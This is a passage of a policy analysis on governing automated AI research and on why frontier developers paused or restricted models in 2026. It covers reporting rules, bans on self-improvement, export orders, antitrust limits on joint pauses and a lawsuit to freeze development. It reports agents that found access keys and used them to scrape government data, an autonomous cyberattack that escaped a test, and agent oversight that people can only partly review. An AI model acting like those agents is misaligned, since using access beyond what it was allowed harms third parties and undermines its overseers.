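A protected report may still change nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken the law. The AI Office is better placed, because it could learn from a tip which unreleased model to ask about, and companies can be fined for answering its formal requests falsely.

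*California SB 53 September 2025* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information every year from 2027 on the reports that covered employees make. Few reports could mean that employees saw few dangers or that they were afraid to report them. Anonymous staff surveys, which the Code of Practice already suggests, would help to show which.

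## Can law steer the direction of research?

Almost no law governs a developer's research plans, and product law is poorly suited to governing them. An inspector can test a product such as a doll or an AI model, but a research programme may never lead to anything the company sells. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's approval for the plan Altman announced in October 2025, in a post that Pistillo quotes. The company aimed to have an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

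Legislators also deliberately exempt research, as the EU did in the AI Act, and they have good reasons. Nobody can reliably predict which research will prove useful, and officials are likely to be worse at it than researchers. Most experiments harm nobody until someone applies the results, and other laws can deal with the application. Licensing would burden universities and small laboratories most, and it could delay safety research, such as studies of models deliberately trained to deceive. Governments that chose which scientific theories to back have sometimes done great damage. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics in 1948 in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity, and its biology took decades to recover.

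These reasons apply less well to automated AI research. The experiments themselves can harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. The results also need no separate application, because a company that discovers a faster way to train models can use it on its next model immediately.

### How much of the work AI now does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to grade the work on a scale of automation. Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Park adds that outsiders could verify the index only with a common method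 and a check on the judging model, either by a third party or with another company's model.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better at deciding which problems matter, and Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. For example, in one recurring test, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

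A share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates this speedup, drawing on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

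Anthropic's policy commits it to respond when automation of R&D reaches certain levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and thinks Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

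### A coding agent and a training pipeline

Much of the debate concerns recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Lorica instead distinguishes an AI system that makes a limited improvement from one that improves the process for generating further improvements. He asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and what difference it makes if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best result.

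Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to speed up the company's training pipeline, the software that feeds data to the chips and updates the model. In March the agent rewrites one routine and an engineer checks the change. In April it designs 200 experiments, runs them overnight and adopts the best result. The engineer reads a summary. In May the company uses the faster pipeline to train the agent's successor, which takes over the job. An engineer still sets the goal and a manager approves each training run.

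| Rule | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports on automation (ARI) | Little to report | More computing power on autonomous work, less human review | A notice within four business days if the change is material |
| Evaluation before a model helps build its successor | Required if any help counts | Required | Required again for the new agent |
| Ban on fully autonomous self-improvement | Legal | Legal | Legal, because people set the goal and approve the run |
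| Ban on using AI to improve AI development | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Ban on superintelligence | Legal | Legal | Legal unless the successor surpasses people |

Both bans on self-improvement fail. The narrow one does not apply if a manager signs a form, and the broad one would forbid work that programmers at every AI developer now do daily.

ARI's plan avoids the problem because officials would measure automation without deciding when it becomes self-improvement. It borrows from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and disclose major events within four business days. Developers would report confidentially what share of their computing power goes to autonomous work and what share of AI outputs a person examined. They would also have to show that human oversight is meaningful, for instance that people can step in before the company uses an output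 and that outputs don't arrive too fast for a supervisor to check each one. The developer in the example would probably fail that last condition in April.

Confidential reports can be franker than public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, which METR read, it added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Under ARI's plan, officials would see both statements. ARI would use the findings to tighten reporting duties and later safety standards, but the reports would not by themselves stop anything, and a developer would still decide which changes are "material".

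A milder bill by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would let federal evaluators request a developer's own figures on AI-driven development, including work that no person reviewed, according to Whitesides' office (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Before a model's release, evaluators would also test whether it can do AI research alone. The power to request figures comes through testing agreements between government and industry, so a company without an agreement might escape it.

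Requiring companies to evaluate a model before it helps build its successor would affect research more directly, since they would have to wait for the result. Lawmakers would need to define "helps build". As with reassessments of internal models, they could tie the duty to new permissions, such as when a model is first allowed to change training code or start training runs. Some proposals would instead require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to research tools. Such a rule could also push a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

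The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September with Casar as a sponsor. MeriTalk reports that it would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, which its developer may learn only after training it. The pause would stop the work earlier, but Congress would still have to define "advanced".

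A ban on specific acts would be easier to enforce. Lawmakers could forbid any training run above a certain size unless a named person has reviewed the changes AI agents made to the training code. But the review could become a formality. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Automated monitors covered all agent actions, but people reviewed only about 50 cases a week. Engineers also check code in their ordinary work, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 cases, but nobody could read everything that 30,000 agents do.

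### Research on people, viruses and embryos

Governments have steered research in medicine and biology for decades, with mixed results.

The United States began to require ethics review of research on people in 1974, after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. A review board must approve a federally funded study before it starts. The rule is enforceable because institutions that break it can lose federal funding. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days.

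The boards have made consent and risk checks routine, but in 2023 Congress's audit office still wanted regulators to find a way to measure how well the boards protect people. Private research can fall outside the rules. When Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to study their emotions, Cornell University's board decided it did not need to review the Cornell researchers' work, because Facebook had run the experiment. Under the federal rules, boards must also ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. The rules govern how scientists treat their subjects but not which topics they choose, so they don't address the main worry about automated AI research, which is where it leads.

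Rules on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, are closer to that worry. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Funded laboratories stopped because they depended on the money. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals, but only a handful of projects went through it over the next five years. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains without asking the federal agency that had funded some of their tools. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and that the hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original strain. AI developers could likewise tell a regulator that their money was private and that their work did not meet the definition. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt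 to funding.

Britain's limit on embryo research has held best. Since 1990 scientists have needed a licence for each project, and they may not keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the first sign of the structure that becomes the spine, whichever comes first. Breaking the limit can bring up to ten years in prison. Inspectors can check compliance by counting days, and few laboratories do this work. The rule hardly restricted research until 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York first kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and then ended their experiments. Since then, scientists have pressed for a longer limit, and the British regulator proposed 28 days in 2024. Researchers can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the law does not clearly cover.

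AI research has nothing like an embryo's age for an inspector to check, and frontier developers don't depend on public grants. The nearest equivalent is computing power, which Anthropic calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An inspector can establish how many chips a company used for a training run more easily than what the researchers hoped to learn from it. But a limit on computing power would need regular revision, as the compute thresholds in existing laws do. Unlike the 14-day rule in its first decades, it would also restrict work that developers are already doing.

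### Constitutional objections

The US Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do experiments, but the First Amendment protects scientific publication. Two federal appeals courts have also held that computer code can be protected speech, though one of them added that government may regulate what the code does. A limit on training runs would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a training method, because the limit concerns what a company does with its computers. Developers could still argue that the government was using the limit to suppress knowledge indirectly.

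Vagueness is a more serious objection to a criminal ban. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. An engineer who faced 20 years in prison for helping build a system that "surpasses human intelligence" would have a strong argument, since experts disagree about what that means. A ban on starting a training run above a stated size without approval would not have this problem.

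The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects scientific research but allows proportionate limits. Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research, yet the country has banned most research on human embryos since 1991. An EU limit on automated AI research could probably survive a challenge under the Charter if legislators tied it to a serious danger and exempted small academic projects.

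### Paying for a different direction

Law can also steer research by making some of it more profitable. The American Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for medicines against rare diseases. Companies marketed about ten such medicines in the decade before the act and have marketed hundreds since. Some companies also won the benefits for narrow uses of drugs that already sold widely, so subsidies, like bans, need to define carefully what they cover.

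Direct public funding is small compared with the developers' budgets. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, while Altman has said that training GPT-4 alone cost over $100 million. Such grants can support work that companies neglect, but they won't draw companies away from automating their own research.

Conditions on government purchasing would apply to the companies themselves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A government could similarly refuse to buy from developers that let unevaluated models help develop their successors. This leverage is limited because a developer can give up the contract. The 2025 order also shows that officials may use purchasing for political ends.

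Required spending on safety research would affect every developer. According to Park, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research computing for safety in one week of July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists have called for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety. A minimum share would not necessarily slow other work. A company that doubled its computing while raising the safety share from 6% to 33% would still have over 40% more computing for everything else.

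Companies could also relabel projects. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. The same method made ChatGPT commercially successful. Park suggests that developers publish their categories with their figures and that someone else reclassify a random sample. That would expose careless labelling, but it would not settle how to classify work such as training from human feedback.

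### Evidence that steering works

A rule has steered research only if the work itself changes, not just what the developer calls it. If a developer reported less autonomous research after a limit took effect, an inspector could compare the report with computing logs and with how fast the company's models were improving. The logs would matter more at first, because measures of improvement are too imprecise to show a modest slowdown. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

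Regulators would also have to check whether restricted research had moved elsewhere. After President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion for it. If a limit on automated AI research reduced it at three American developers while a fourth company or a foreign laboratory took on their staff and projects, the limit would have changed who did the research but not its direction.

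Reporting duties need a different test of whether they steer research. Before the first reports arrive, officials could write down which results would lead them to act, for example two quarters in which autonomous work grew and human review shrank. If the reports then showed those results and neither the company's plans nor the standards changed, the reports would have informed officials but not affected the direction of research.

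## What has made developers delay or stop?

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back their most capable models or stopped training them. News reports often use "pausing" for four different actions: delaying a release, limiting access to selected customers, withdrawing a model from people who already use it, and halting training or research. After any of the first three, the developer can keep using the model in-house and training its successor.

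| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Kind of act | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Limited access | Its own view of the model's hacking ability |
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone | Withdrawal | An export control order |
| 26 June | OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group | Limited access | A government request |
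| July | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Halt | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training again | Halt | Its agents' behaviour on US government websites |
| Late September | OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed release | Its researchers' security concerns |

No regulator used product safety law to bring about any of these decisions.

### Mythos and the June export order

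Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Although no law required it, Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction didn't stop Anthropic's own research with the model, and that same month the company was testing how well Mythos Preview could speed up AI training code.

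The model's abilities alarmed the Trump administration, which had previously opposed most AI regulation. On 2 June the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, and the government gets no veto. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out that developers keep control of the release date.

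Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models. It said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users.

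The department began restoring access on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Anthropic began supplying it to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. By then the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day, DW reported.

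The department relied on a 2018 export control law and on a rule meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. It often sends companies private letters under such powers, usually about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, because in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members of Congress think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted the restriction less than three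 weeks after imposing it.

In practice the order worked much like a product recall. Officials learned of a fault, the product left the market, and it returned after the maker improved it. But export control officials consider who might obtain a technology, not whether it is safe for the public, and Anthropic could have complied by serving only Americans. The order also affected work inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States until the department exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Few measures against a frontier developer have affected internal use so directly, though this one restricted employees based on their nationality rather than the risk of their work.

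OpenAI then limited a launch without being ordered to, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI also said that cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Officials had no evident legal power to forbid an American launch, but they had just shown that they could make one impractical. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

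### OpenAI's two training halts

OpenAI's July halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman told reporters that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to stop training. The halt was partial, according to the title of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety.

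The second halt began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had done things nobody asked them to do. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two of the incidents. In one, agents found developers' access keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education. In the other, they copied information from the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere online. All the information was already public. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

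Florida has been in court against OpenAI since June, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a lawsuit about ChatGPT's safety. The state went further in September and asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training the week before, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026). *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the pause came after "Florida's filing". That is accurate if the filing is the June lawsuit, but the September request came after the pause and so cannot have caused it. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. If Florida wins, a lawsuit over a product already on sale will have led to control over the development of new models.

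A few days after the second halt, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). This is the best evidence in the record for leaving decisions to people inside the company, since staff objected before the launch and management listened. The training halts are weaker evidence because OpenAI stopped only after its agents had affected outsiders, and in June its staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

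### Has an EU rule held up a frontier model?

There is no public case of the AI Act making a developer delay or stop. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only after the export order and OpenAI's first halt, and so far the Commission has publicly used them only to request information.

EU data protection law has stopped or delayed AI products several times. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. That June, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator complained that it had received too little information. In June 2024, Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe and stopped preparing to train models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened.

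Meta's case shows that a European regulator can influence training, at least when the training uses Europeans' data. But these authorities were protecting privacy, and people outside Europe could use the products throughout. Their powers would not have helped against a model that was dangerously good at hacking but had been trained on lawful data.

The AI Act may have caused delays that developers never disclosed. For example, a developer might have tested a model for another week to satisfy the Code of Practice. Researchers could look for such delays by comparing launch dates in Europe and the United States, and the AI Office could ask companies whether they had changed a planned launch date and why.

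### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A 2024 revision let Anthropic use interim safeguards first. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic never announced a halt to training under either version.

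The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy keeps a narrower promise to delay, which applies as long as Anthropic itself judges that it has a significant lead.

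In June the company partly returned to the idea of pausing, writing that it expected to slow down or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited the February change. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

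Anthropic can answer that warning about a race is consistent with taking part in it, if leaving would only give someone else the lead. But every developer can give this answer, which weakens it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue. Staff, journalists and rivals could also hold Anthropic to its old promise without first proving who was ahead, an advantage the new policy gives up.

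### The competition problem

Appeals to stop voluntarily have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Reliable proof that its rivals had stopped would not be enough to make a company stop, because it would then have even more to gain by continuing, so an agreement would also need penalties. Anthropic's offer in June describes an easier problem. A company that would rather stop together with its rivals than win the race needs only reliable proof that they have stopped.

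Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

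### Would a joint pause break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to produce less. A contract in which developers promise not to train or release models closely resembles an agreement to produce less.

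Felstead shows how the risk depends on the design, using a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, because there is no agreement.
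- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. However, one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
- If the companies sign a contract with one another, a court might condemn it automatically.

The duties to notify, verify and punish defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an agreement.

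Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where most of the people at risk are not customers. But a company could spend years in court finding out, and would owe three times the damages if it lost.

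On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give customers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own.

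Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, especially since OpenAI's halt two weeks later had an obvious separate cause. The complaint also relies on a July statement asking for government support, although American law generally protects companies that jointly ask government to act. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because the companies' lawyers now have to assume that customers will sue over any real agreement.

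Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which did not provide for a slowdown. The accord promises outside safety checks but has no mandatory timetable or sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

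Federal antitrust agencies could publish guidance on safety agreements, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if the government sponsors and supervises their agreement, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But Congress wrote that law to increase production, and a pause would reduce it. The safest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross a specified threshold, because a company that stops to obey the law is not conspiring with its competitors.

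### The suit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to do what neither Congress nor the companies had done. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

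- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- putting advanced systems into use despite the risk of a catastrophe
- putting into use systems that break into other people's computers
- putting into use systems that their developers may lose control of

The complaint also calls this conduct a public nuisance. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

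The nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. They also want to stop the companies from using AI systems to conduct or direct research on more capable ones without human control. The order would therefore directly limit what the companies research and how fast, including work they never release. Unlike a joint pause, it would carry little antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a court.

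To sue under California law, the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as all private plaintiffs must. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the groups may be able to meet this requirement.

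Proving that the practices are unlawful will be harder. No statute forbids building superintelligence or automating AI research, and a chief executive's warning does not make either illegal. The hacking claim is the strongest, because laws prohibit unauthorised access and the July attack is well documented. But that attack began in a badly isolated test, so it justifies an order about isolation much more easily than a ban on every more capable model.

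A judge would also need a way to tell whether a new system is "more capable". A model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or improve only when it has more time to reason. Courts can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the order is clear enough to follow. Developers outside the case could continue. California judges may also refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and the companies can argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

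No court had ruled by early December. A narrower order would fit the evidence better. For example, a judge could forbid tests of hacking ability on any system with a route to the internet until an outside expert had checked the system's isolation. An inspector could check a company's compliance with that order without measuring how capable its models were.
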